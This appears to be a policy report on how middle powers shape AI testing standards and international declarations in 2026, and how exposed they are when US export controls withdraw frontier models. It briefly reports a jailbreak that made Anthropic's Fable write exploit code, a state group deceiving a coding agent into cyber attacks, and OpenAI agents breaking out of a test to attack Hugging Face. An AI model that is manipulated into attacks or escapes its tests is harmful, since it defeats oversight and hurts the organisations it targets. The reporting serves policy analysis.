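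### Who writes the testing methods

Middle powers have done most of their technical work through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It links government testing bodies from Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. China is not a member. The group dropped "AI Safety Institutes" from its name in December 2025, when Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The network has no authority over developers, so members gain influence mainly by lending staff to run tests and write guidance.

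The network's first best-practice guide, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), tells outside evaluators how to choose a test, get a model's best performance and check automated grading against human judgement. It builds mainly on a NIST draft. In February, NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) said that the members' preliminary consensus reflected many of the efforts of CAISI, the American testing body. It added that CAISI would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network.

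The country with the largest AI industry thus supplied the starting text. But the guide also refers evaluators to Singapore's advice on testing applications, and recommends Singapore's Moonshot software and Britain's Inspect as sources of ready-made tests. None of these contributions required the country to have a frontier developer.

The members have so far agreed on the easier part of testing. The guide mostly covers multiple-choice and open-ended questions. It leaves out tests of safeguards, of AI agents and of how a model tends to behave, which are the tests most relevant to the escapes and break-ins of 2026.

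The network ran a joint exercise to try out agent testing on data leaks, fraud and cyber attacks. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) lists participants from nine members, including Australia and Kenya but not the United States, and examines results in languages such as Kiswahili, Telugu and Farsi. In earlier work led by Singapore and Japan, experts translated or checked test questions in ten languages, according to Singapore AISI's *Improving methodologies for AI model evaluations across global languages*. Kenya, which has more fluent Kiswahili speakers than California, can supply experts to judge whether a safeguard works in that language.

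### Singapore's influence and its limits

Singapore has no frontier developer, but it has gained more influence over AI testing than its size would suggest. It specialises in testing applications, meaning products that businesses build on someone else's model. In a 2025 pilot, Singapore paired 16 specialist testers with 17 organisations using generative AI in fields such as finance and health care, according to PR Newswire's *Singapore Unveils Insights from World's First Technical Testing of Real World Applications* (2025). The lessons went into the advice that the network's guide now cites. This work required businesses that use AI, but not a company that trains it. Singapore has also pushed for a global standard for testing generative AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Singapore pushes for global standard to test generative AI*.

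Singapore can also bring rivals together. In April 2025 it hosted a conference that led to the Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities for AI safety. More than 100 researchers and officials from 11 countries contributed, including Americans and Chinese, according to InfoCom's *Η «Συμφωνία της Σιγκαπούρης» θέτει τις βάσεις για κοινή στρατηγική στην ΤΝ* (2025). The document left out policy and law, which presumably made it easier for both sides to take part. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, has cited Singapore's safety institute as a model for every country, and OpenAI highlighted it in an article on safety standards, according to CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards*.

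This standing has not given Singapore much control over developers. Anthropic signed an agreement with Singapore's government in October 2026 on model evaluation, testing standards and incident response, but the agreement gives no priority access to unreleased models, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*. The same article says OpenAI promised to alert Singapore's agencies once it was confident that an incident had occurred, but set no deadline. OpenAI's Chris Lehane said the company was waiting to see whether the government would impose one.

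Money may explain some of the attention Singapore gets. Its sovereign wealth fund, GIC, is a major investor in Anthropic and led a US$30 billion funding round in February 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety*. Few middle powers could invest on that scale. But buying shares in a frontier developer is different from building one, and Singapore had begun its testing work before GIC first invested.

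### Countries short of experts

Clear cases of a country losing influence because it lacked industry experts are harder to find. Australia is a partial example. It had no safety institute when it joined the network's exercise on agents, so it borrowed experts from CSIRO's Data61, the University of New South Wales, the Gradient Institute and two small companies, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). Australia could therefore find enough people to take part, but Britain, Singapore and Japan led the exercise.

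Singapore led without a frontier developer, so Australia's smaller role probably had more to do with its lack of an institute than its lack of an AI industry. Australia did lead one area jointly with Canada, the network's work on the risks of AI-generated content, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The new Australian institute contributed to the July guide (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models*, 2026). But the three papers on open questions that members published around the same time came from Singapore, Canada and France (AISI, *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*, 2026).

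Australia's disadvantage is probably greater at ISO and IEC, where many of the experts work for companies. But even ATSE, which warns of lost influence over standards, gives no example of it.

A national AI industry matters more clearly in the G7's Hiroshima Process, which Japan launched in 2023. Under its reporting framework, AI developers voluntarily describe how they follow an international code of conduct, and the OECD publishes their answers. The number of organisations reporting rose from 19 in April 2025 to 31 in October 2026, but the number of Japanese companies stayed at seven, as 春夏冬 points out. Foreign organisations therefore supply most of the information in a system that Japan helps run. A country with no AI companies could read the reports but not contribute any.

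### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, started the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, published on 21 September 2026. The official list in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) has leaders or ministers from 20 countries, including Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, plus the president of the European Commission.

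France is not on the list of signatories, although early reports disagreed about whether it had signed. Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that the United States, China, Britain, Japan and India are also missing. South Korea is missing too. Stanciuc counted 21 countries, perhaps counting Finland twice because its president and prime minister both signed.

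The leaders called for mandatory testing before release, independent evaluators with enough access to assess the risks, and shared reporting of serious incidents, but they did not promise to pass any law. They asked UN members only to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards and help verify compliance, although The Straits Times described the Call as a demand for binding international oversight.

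Signatories with AI developers received no special treatment. Canada has Cohere and the United Arab Emirates has the Falcon models, but both signed on the same terms as Iceland and Moldova. Finland and Norway gathered the signatures, though neither appears in Stanford HAI's count of notable models for 2025. The Call is good evidence that a country can convene others without an AI industry, though it required almost nothing of the signatories.

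The Call, which asked for shared incident reporting, came out two days after the Australian Prime Minister's office learned of the Medicare breach. But it gave Australia no right to information about the breach.

### The Paris Declaration

The Paris Declaration of 9 November went further because companies signed it too. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), President Macron brought together about fifty participants, some by video. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments as signatories: Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. The nine companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. A Canadian list, reported in Sabah's *Ülkeler ve teknoloji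 devleri birleşti! Yapay zekaya karşı 3 kritik hamle* (2026), adds the Japanese developer Sakana AI and several civil-society groups. The declaration remains open to new signatories.

The US Treasury secretary attended in Paris, but the United States did not sign. Australia, Singapore, Germany and China aren't on the Dutch government's list of signatories either. Google, Meta and xAI, three of the biggest American developers, are also absent from the list. But all three signed a voluntary White House accord on frontier safety that autumn, along with Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

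| Subject | Call for Control | Paris Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Independent testing | Leaders call for it to be mandatory before release | Developers commit to support it "where appropriate" |
| Incidents | Leaders call for shared reporting | Signatories "recognize the value" of sharing and of exploring a mechanism for it |
| Shutting models down | Not covered | Developers commit to have a way to do it, including during training |
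| Whistleblowers | Not covered | Governments commit to offer confidential channels |
| New international body | Leaders ask UN members to explore one | Not proposed |

The promise on shutdown is the most specific, and also covers models that a company uses only internally. The promise on testing is weaker than it looks, because developers agreed to support independent evaluation in ways "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that already works with Britain's AISI therefore need not admit anyone new. Signatories also agreed to publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format and create a public repository for them. If they do, this would help countries with small institutes. The French presidency's announcement gave no timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

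France and Canada, which have AI developers, took on the same duties as Sierra Leone and gained no better access to American models. Their companies may have benefited from the declaration's wording, in which developers acknowledged both the danger of people removing models' safeguards and the need to preserve the benefits of open-weight development. That wording suits Mistral and Hugging Face, whose businesses depend on open models, though the declaration doesn't show who asked for it. Companies could also sign when their governments didn't, as Black Forest Labs did in Germany and Domyn did in Italy.

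Having an AI developer therefore gives a country's industry a voice in such talks, but does not necessarily give its government more power. France is the best test because in 2026 it had Mistral, held the G7 presidency and was the host in Paris. It still could not persuade the United States to join either the G7 group or the declaration.

### Agreements without Washington and Beijing

Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) accepts that the Call for Control is "just a call to action", but suggests it may be a sign that middle powers are building the tools and networks they need to coordinate. Much of this work doesn't depend on the superpowers. Countries can agree on how to test a model, what counts as a serious incident and whom to call when one happens. The Singaporean minister Tan Kiat How argued in The Straits Times' *Countries can find common ground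 on AI safeguards, incident reporting* (2026) that they can do this without regulating AI identically. If a disaster later made the United States and China willing to negotiate, the two countries could adopt methods that middle powers were already using.

Sceptics can point to how often the United States and China have stayed out of international AI agreements. Gamereactor's *United States and China refuse to sign international military AI declaration* reports that both declined to sign a declaration at a summit in February 2026, and that only 35 of the more than 80 countries there endorsed it. UA.News reports that a White House official called France's G7 proposal vague and expressed concern about bureaucracy. At the October conference where Gill praised Singapore, the White House's national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, said that cyber security could not be left to slow international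 institutions. China has been more willing to join broad statements, but it signed neither the Call nor the Paris Declaration.

The sceptics are right about the strongest measures, because only the government where a developer is based can reliably stop a training run or open the company's laboratories to inspectors. A treaty without the United States and China would leave both governments free to decide whether to take these measures.

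Middle powers can influence the rules that apply when a company sells its models abroad by agreeing on a standard and then each writing it into their own law. If Australia, Canada, Singapore and the EU all required the same incident report by the same deadline, a developer would need only one procedure, and refusing would shut it out of four markets instead of one. OpenAI might not object, since Lehane has said it supports such rules and wants common international standards. Testing methods could gain force in a similar way. The EU's code of practice already requires developers' evaluations to be valid and reproducible, as NAAIMES notes, and the network could define in detail how to show that.

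Judging by France and Canada, a modest AI industry adds little to a country's influence on international standards and agreements. A frontier developer might add a lot, because its government could offer to restrain it in exchange for American or Chinese restraint. Britain has no such developer, so it will try persuasion. In 2027 it will chair the G20, which includes both the United States and China, and Burnham wants to use the presidency to broker a global agreement on AI. The United States will take over the G7 presidency the same year.

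## Defence and cyber security when foreign access can be withdrawn

Middle powers have to defend their networks while they negotiate shared standards, which can take years. Frontier models have become useful for that defence, but in June 2026 the US government cut off its allies' access to two of the most capable ones in a single evening. The Australian Academy of Science made this episode its main evidence for building AI capability at home. How far the episode supports that conclusion depends on whether a home-built model could have replaced what Australians lost.

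### Why defenders want frontier models

Almost all software contains mistakes, and some of them let an outsider take control of the computer it runs on. Finding such a flaw can take a skilled person weeks of reading code, and a frontier model can search far more code in the same time. Defenders can use what the model finds to repair the software before attackers use the same information to break in.

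*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how AI has been used for both cyber attack and defence. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the company's coding agent to attack about thirty organisations. The group had falsely presented the work to the model as defensive testing, and the model did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. Only a few intrusions succeeded, and the attackers had to check the model's results because it sometimes made them up. In July 2025 a Google agent called Big Sleep found a critical flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program. Only attackers had known about the flaw, and Big Sleep found it early enough for developers to fix it before anyone exploited it.

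Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that models may already be finding flaws faster than organisations can fix them, which makes early access valuable. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* treats the months between a closed model's release and the arrival of an equally capable open-weight one as preparation time. In those months, defenders with the closed model can search their own systems for flaws before criminals get a similar tool without safeguards. A country whose access is withdrawn has less time to do this.

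The dependence is still limited. Most successful intrusions exploit familiar weaknesses, such as default passwords and unpatched software, which a hospital can fix without a frontier model. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore consider the exposure a future risk rather than an immediate one, though they expect it to grow as models improve.

### The June 2026 withdrawal

In April 2026 Anthropic judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for public release and gave it only to approved organisations. In early June it extended this programme, Project Glasswing, to about 150 more organisations in 15 countries, including the Australian government and private companies, according to Kate Chaney's *Australia gains access to powerful AI amid questions about readiness* (2026), a summary on an Australian MP's website. Before that, only the American and British governments and about 50 American companies had access.

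On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5 was open to the public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a few Glasswing partners. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way to word requests that made Fable identify software flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit one. The US government acted after learning of their report, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

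The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June. It required a licence before the company could provide either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Americans could in principle have kept using both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone within hours. Its older models stayed available.

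The government and the company disagreed about how serious the weakness was. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw Fable, according to The Economist's *Australia locked out of Anthropic’s most advanced AI models*. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) replied that the flaws were minor, already known, and could be found by other public models. The company later reported that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same exploit code.

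That is the company's own account. But ASPI's *US export control on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), a digest from an Australian defence think tank, reports that more than 100 cyber security specialists also asked Washington to lift the ban. The US government's letter gave a different reason from Sacks's. It cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

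Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a second letter on 26 June. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that the letter let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. The approved organisations were American ones that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Fable, the version that ordinary customers had used, remained switched off.

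OpenAI accepted similar limits on the same day without a formal order. It had wanted to release GPT-5.6 widely, but at the government's request it started with about 20 government-approved partners, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (2026). OpenAI said this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default, and the government later dropped the restriction.

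The US government lifted the controls on Anthropic's models on 30 June, and Fable returned to customers worldwide the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The company promised the government expanded early access to future models, and staff and computing power to test them. According to Information Age, Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement.

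| From | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public | A few Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | Approved American organisations |
| 1 July | The public | Approved American organisations |

### A new use of export law

The letter relied on two legal powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The department's regulations also let it require a licence when the risk that a product will reach military intelligence services in certain countries is unacceptable. It can do this through a private "is-informed" letter, which takes effect without public consultation. The department had fairly regularly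 sent these letters to American chip companies about particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

Earlier AI-related export controls had covered chips and, on paper, model weights. Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the order was the first time the government had used export controls to restrict access to a model. The order also applied to every foreign person, although the rule on military intelligence covers a short list of countries.

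It is doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export, because the customer receives answers but never the weights. The Commerce Department said in opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software wasn't an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the department lacked the power to control it.

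Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers how the government might reply that access could amount to a slow transfer of the technology. A rival can ask a model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a method called distillation. But the export rules don't count giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program as an export, even though engineers can partly reconstruct its source code. The same reasoning would seem to exclude access to a model.

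An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on these grounds on 23 June, and the government lifted the controls a week later. Even a strong legal case gives an ally little protection, because officials can cut off access in an evening and a court takes much longer to restore it. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told Congress that no other agencies had formally reviewed the order and that the law didn't require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

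### What allies lost

The order made no exception for Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, which share intelligence with the United States in the Five Eyes alliance. Britain's AISI had helped test Fable's safeguards before its release, but it lost access too. *The US government can shut off access to AI at will* (Hyland-Wood, Perrin and Guihot, 2026) reports that researchers, clinicians and analysts in Australia lost the models with no warning and no backup plan. Australian security agencies had gained access to Mythos Preview only about two weeks before the order. When Fable came back in July, the agencies still couldn't use Mythos.

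Customers who used the models through large cloud platforms lost access at the same time, because the licence requirement applied to Anthropic on every platform. Hosting the models in an American company's data centre in Sydney would not have kept them running. Training them there probably wouldn't have helped either, since Anthropic would still have had to obey the order.

Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the loss stunted allies' cyber capabilities, but the practical damage was probably modest. Fable had been public for only three days, so few organisations can have depended on it, and customers could switch to Anthropic's older models or a competitor's. Withdrawing a model that hospitals and banks had used for a year would do far more harm.

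The political reaction was larger. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, compared reliance on a few advanced models to the concentrated risks that the 2008 financial crisis exposed. France's president warned that European governments couldn't build on models that someone might switch off overnight. European policymakers called for support for Mistral and more computing capacity.

A long ban would also harm the United States. Helen Toner of Georgetown University told The Economist that the approach was "totally untenable" as a long-term policy because American AI companies employ many foreigners. The companies also earn a growing share of their revenue abroad. But short or partial restrictions are much easier to sustain, as British testers found in September. The United States can also restrict a model before its release, as it did with GPT-5.6. Foreign users then lose no existing access and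 have less reason to complain.

### Whether a smaller developer would have helped

A modest domestic AI industry would have made very little difference to Australia in the June 2026 episode. A model from an Australian company like Mistral might have replaced Fable for drafting documents or writing ordinary software, but Australians could still use Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 for those tasks. For finding difficult flaws in software, a model well behind the frontier could not have replaced Mythos.

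It would have mattered more if Washington had cut off every American model. Much defensive work, including sorting alerts, reviewing code and deciding which repairs to make first, doesn't need a frontier model. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that a weaker national model would give a country "a floor, not parity". Anthropic's tests suggest that such a model could still do routine work fairly well, since weaker models found the same flaws as Fable. But a government could get much the same protection by keeping a good open-weight model on its own machines. A domestic developer's main advantage would be that it could make the next version.

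A frontier developer might also have changed the politics. The Economist compares the order to the McMahon Act of 1946, in which Congress ended nuclear cooperation with all foreign countries. These included Britain, which had shared its early research with the United States during the war. Full cooperation resumed only after Britain had shown that it could build its own bomb. If AI follows the same pattern, a country regains access by showing that it can do without it, and a developer well behind the frontier cannot show that. Catching up requires imported chips, and Leicht doubts that a US administration that had just refused an ally access to Fable would sell it enough to train an unrestricted equivalent.

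### Open-weight models as a fallback

The best-documented test of this fallback came a month after the order. On 16 July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a very large model whose weights it planned to publish by 27 July. A week later the British and American government testers, UK AISI and CAISI, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which compared the model with leading closed models from American companies.

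One test, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs and measures how far it gets towards exploiting them, up to running code of the attacker's choice. The other test, The Last Ones, is AISI's simulated attack on a small company network.

| Result | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench flaws fully exploited, out of 41 | 0 | 20 on average |
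| Steps completed in The Last Ones, out of 32 | 17 on average | 28.5 on average |
| Full completions of The Last Ones, in 10 attempts | 1 | 6 and 7 for the two best |

Kimi K3 was well behind the closed models but ahead of GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model in June. It scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, compared with 24 per cent for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 also completed the simulated attack once, about three months after AISI reported the first completion by any model, while GLM-5.2 reached only step 11. Open-weight models therefore follow closed models quickly, but are much less reliable at the hardest tasks.

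The testers could run only a few evaluations because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and the simulated network had no active defenders. They also switched off the closed models' safeguards, which makes the gap look larger than it would be for many customers. Fable passes blocked requests to the older Opus 4.8, whereas Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks. An Australian bank with ordinary access to Fable might therefore lose less capability by switching to Kimi K3 than the gap in scores implies, but an agency switching from Mythos would face the full gap.

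Hugging Face used open-weight models to defend itself in July when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked the company, according to The Decoder.

AISI's July estimate that open-weight models trailed by four to seven months on cyber tasks didn't include Kimi K3. The institute also cautioned against using the estimate to predict whether open-weight models would match the sharp improvement that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. Closed models have improved much further since, and by December two of them could reliably break into Zero Energy. The July scores are therefore a poor guide to what a country would lose today if its access were withdrawn. In *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, Winter-Levy (2026) calls the gap between the best systems and cheap or open alternatives the "frontier premium". He expects the United States to restrict access most aggressively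 when that gap is large and progress is fast, which is also when the alternatives would be the poorest substitutes.

Criminals can download the same files, so a country could lose its best defensive tools while its attackers kept models only a few months behind the frontier. This is a reason to install a fallback and practise with it before access is withdrawn, because an attack could come while a ministry was still setting one up.

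### The political risk of relying on Chinese releases

Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and the supply of new ones could end. Beijing might restrict them, for instance if someone used a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests. Companies might also stop publishing weights because they earn too little from it. ASPI reports that a former Hugging Face manager for the Asia-Pacific region has raised this second risk.

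Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, of using distillation to copy its models' abilities. If distillation explains part of their progress, and American companies learn to prevent it, Chinese open-weight models may fall further behind.

China also has diplomatic reasons to keep supplying other countries. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) reports that President Xi Jinping, speaking in Shanghai the day after Kimi K3's release, promised AI cooperation across Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia through a new international organisation. A country that accepted such help would still depend on a foreign government's goodwill.

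Washington might restrict this fallback too. In July there were reports that it was considering limits on access to Chinese open-weight models. An association of small technology companies objected on 22 July, and two days later Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta, Mistral and others argued that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. OpenAI and Anthropic were arguing the opposite that week, according to Woodward and Rogoyski.

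If the United States asked its allies to follow such limits, it could control both Australia's main supply and its backup. The United Arab Emirates has already accepted limits on technology cooperation with China under its AI partnership with the United States. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend keeping lawfully obtained weights, and the machines to run them, instead of counting on downloading a model later. Governments can do the same with American and European open-weight models, which carry less political risk.

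### The comparison with Galileo

Advocates of building at home can point to satellite navigation. For years the United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal, and after it stopped in 2000 it kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington. Russia revived its system and China built another, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that American promises about AI are even harder to rely on, because the models belong to companies that answer to their shareholders and creditors as well as to their government. The June order also led to an actual loss of access, which had previously been only a possibility.

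This explains why allies want an alternative, but not why they should build one at the frontier. The requirements for a navigation system are fairly stable, so Galileo remains useful even when GPS improves. But cyber defenders have to keep up with attackers, and the cost of training a leading model has been growing by a factor of about two to three and a half each year. An allied frontier model would therefore need rebuilding almost as soon as it was finished.

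Galileo is useful even when GPS is working, because a receiver that combines both signals can determine its position more accurately. A weaker AI model adds much less when a stronger one is available, so it would probably have few users unless foreign access was withdrawn.

A fallback for AI also costs far less than Galileo did, because any government can copy an open-weight model and store it until it is needed, whereas Europe had to build its own satellites. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that running such models for government and critical infrastructure would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of US dollars.

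### Military dependence on foreign suppliers

Armed forces depend on foreign technology companies for satellite communications and images as well as AI models. *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* (Gupta, 2026) reports that in 2022 Ukrainian sea drones heading for Russian warships in Crimea lost their connection and washed ashore. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX runs the Starlink satellite network, had decided not to activate the service there. In 2026 the American company Planet Labs said it would withhold satellite images of Iran and the surrounding war zone indefinitely, at the White House's request, and release them only case by case.

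In both cases a supplier limited a military or public capability, and the countries affected could not overrule it. But a domestic AI developer would not replace the services that Starlink and Planet Labs provide, so an army with an excellent national model could still lose the communications and images that the model needs.

A supplier can also do harm without withdrawing access. Gupta describes a "soft kill switch", in which a company slows its responses, quietly makes the model less accurate or substitutes an older version. In combat even a short delay could matter, and the customer might not be able to prove that anything had changed. A government could detect some of this by regularly running the same tests on the model, which requires evaluators but not a national AI company. It could avoid the problem by running a model on its own machines.

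A country that hosts its AI on its own territory gains some protection from foreign legal orders, but also creates a target for an enemy. During the war between the United States and Iran that began in February 2026, Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. Gupta calls these the first publicly confirmed military strikes on commercial AI infrastructure. A country can easily store copies of a model's weights in several places, including abroad, but spare data centres to run them are expensive.

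The best defence argument for a modest domestic industry is that it could give a ministry models it can both trust and modify. India bought Rafale fighters from France but not the source code for their radar and mission computer, so it needs French permission to add its own weapons. A ministry that has a model's weights can adapt the model without asking anyone, but it may not want a Chinese model in a weapons system because it can't rule out hidden behaviour. A domestic developer could show officials how it trained the model and change it at their request.

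A trusted ally's developer could do much of this too. France and Canada signed an agreement in June 2026 on exchanging classified information, partly to support cooperation on AI. Buyers would still have to test the models, because one from a friendly supplier may not be suitable. According to ASPI, the Institute of the Estonian Language found that four versions of Mistral's AI scored below 40 per cent at detecting Russian propaganda.

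### Australia's alliances

Australia's alliances did not guarantee it access in June. AUKUS, its security pact with Britain and the United States, includes cooperation on military AI, but the order exempted only Americans and permanent US residents. That month, G7 leaders discussed a "trusted partners" arrangement for access to advanced American models. Australia isn't a G7 member, and the administration reportedly didn't intend to exempt even G7 countries.

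The Australian Signals Directorate responded by stressing its long-standing cooperation with the US government. On 22 June, while the order was still in force, the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes countries said in a joint statement that AI was increasing cyber risk. According to the Directorate's summary, the agencies urged leaders to strengthen resilience and adopt secure practices, which organisations can do without a frontier model.

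A former British intelligence official told The Economist that spy agencies would probably regain access to Mythos but that private firms would find it harder. The directorate had regained access by October, which fits the first part of that forecast. Australian banks and power companies, which also have to withstand attacks, don't have an intelligence alliance to negotiate for them.

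## Computing power: what it costs to build models and to test them

A home-built model could protect Australia from another withdrawal only if the country could afford to train it and keep replacing it. Much of the money would go on compute. Testing models takes compute too, but so much less that a country can easily afford testing without being able to afford training.

### A worked example

Engineers measure a training run in chip-hours, where one chip-hour is one chip working for one hour:

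chip-hours = total operations ÷ (operations per second per chip × utilisation × 3,600)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that it reaches in practice. It is well below 100 per cent because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. The 3,600 converts seconds into hours.

California's threshold for a frontier model is a training run of 10^26 operations. A chip like Nvidia's H100 performs at most 10^15 operations a second, or 1.44 × 10^18 an hour at 40 per cent utilisation, so a run of that size needs about 69 million chip-hours. That would take 10,000 chips about 290 days, or 100,000 chips about 29 days.

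Rental prices vary with the length of the contract and the scarcity of chips. In 2025 an H100 typically cost between US$2 and US$4 an hour, so renting the chips for this run would cost US$140 million to US$280 million. As a rough check, Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a cluster of 100,000 chips costs US$3 billion to US$5 billion to buy, or US$30,000 to US$50,000 per chip. Spread over four years of constant use, that is about US$0.85 to US$1.45 an hour before electricity, staff and the owner's profit.

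| Operations | Chip-hours | Time on 10,000 chips | Chip rental at US$2 to US$4 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 6.9 million | 29 days | US$14–28 million |
| 10^26 | 69 million | 290 days | US$140–280 million |
| 10^27 | 690 million | 8 years | US$1.4–2.8 billion |

A government could buy 10,000 chips for US$300 million to US$500 million and still have them after the run. But the run would take 290 days, which is a long time in this field. If it had started on 1 January 2026, it would have finished in mid-October, after Anthropic had released Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1.

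Electricity is a small part of the cost. A cluster of 10,000 chips would draw 13 to 18 megawatts, based on scaling down Woodward and Rogoyski's figures for a large cluster. At US$100 a megawatt-hour, that would cost roughly US$9 million to US$13 million over the whole run. Getting the power is harder than paying for it, because new power and cooling equipment can take years to arrive.

### What the sum leaves out

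The example covers the cost of one successful run. Before that run, a developer tests ideas on smaller models, and some large runs fail. If this earlier work used two chip-hours for every one in the final run, the chip bill would triple to between US$420 million and US$840 million.

Developers also use compute to generate artificial training data, to train models that grade other models, and to teach a model to reason step by step. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* points out that regulators often leave this compute out of their totals. The omission mattered less when EU officials drafted the AI Act, because pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, then took 90 to 99 per cent of the total.

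Staff are the other large expense. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, AI hardware accounts for between half and two-thirds of development cost, and researchers for between a quarter and half. On those shares, the full cost of developing a model is one and a half to two times the hardware bill. Training data costs extra if the developer has to license it or pay experts to write it.

The developer then has to run the model for its users, which can take more compute than training it. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly US$10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from US$433 million in all of 2023. The chips for the example run would cost less than 3 per cent of that quarter's spending.

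Even a developer that can pay all this may fail to build a cutting-edge model. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, a newsletter article from mid-2026, says that such a model costs billions of dollars and that only five companies had been able to fund one. One of them, Meta, had never produced a cutting-edge general-purpose model.

### Anthropic's disclosure

Developers usually keep their training compute secret, but on 4 December Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed some details in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), a response to an OpenAI proposal for companies to slow down together when their models pass agreed limits. He disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic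 compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

According to a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong (backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*), many models used "considerably less", in Anthropic's words, and the figure covers later training as well as pretraining. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" does not rule out the largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more.

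The example run is therefore larger than most of those that produced the 2026 Claude models, and a middle power could afford to rent the chips for it. The A$200 million a year that the Australian Academy of Science wants for high-performance computing would cover a large part of the rental. But a newcomer that paid for such a run would probably get a weaker model than Claude. Kaplan credits algorithmic progress, meaning better training methods, and Anthropic does not publish most of those. Finding equally good methods would take experiments that are not included in the cost of the run.

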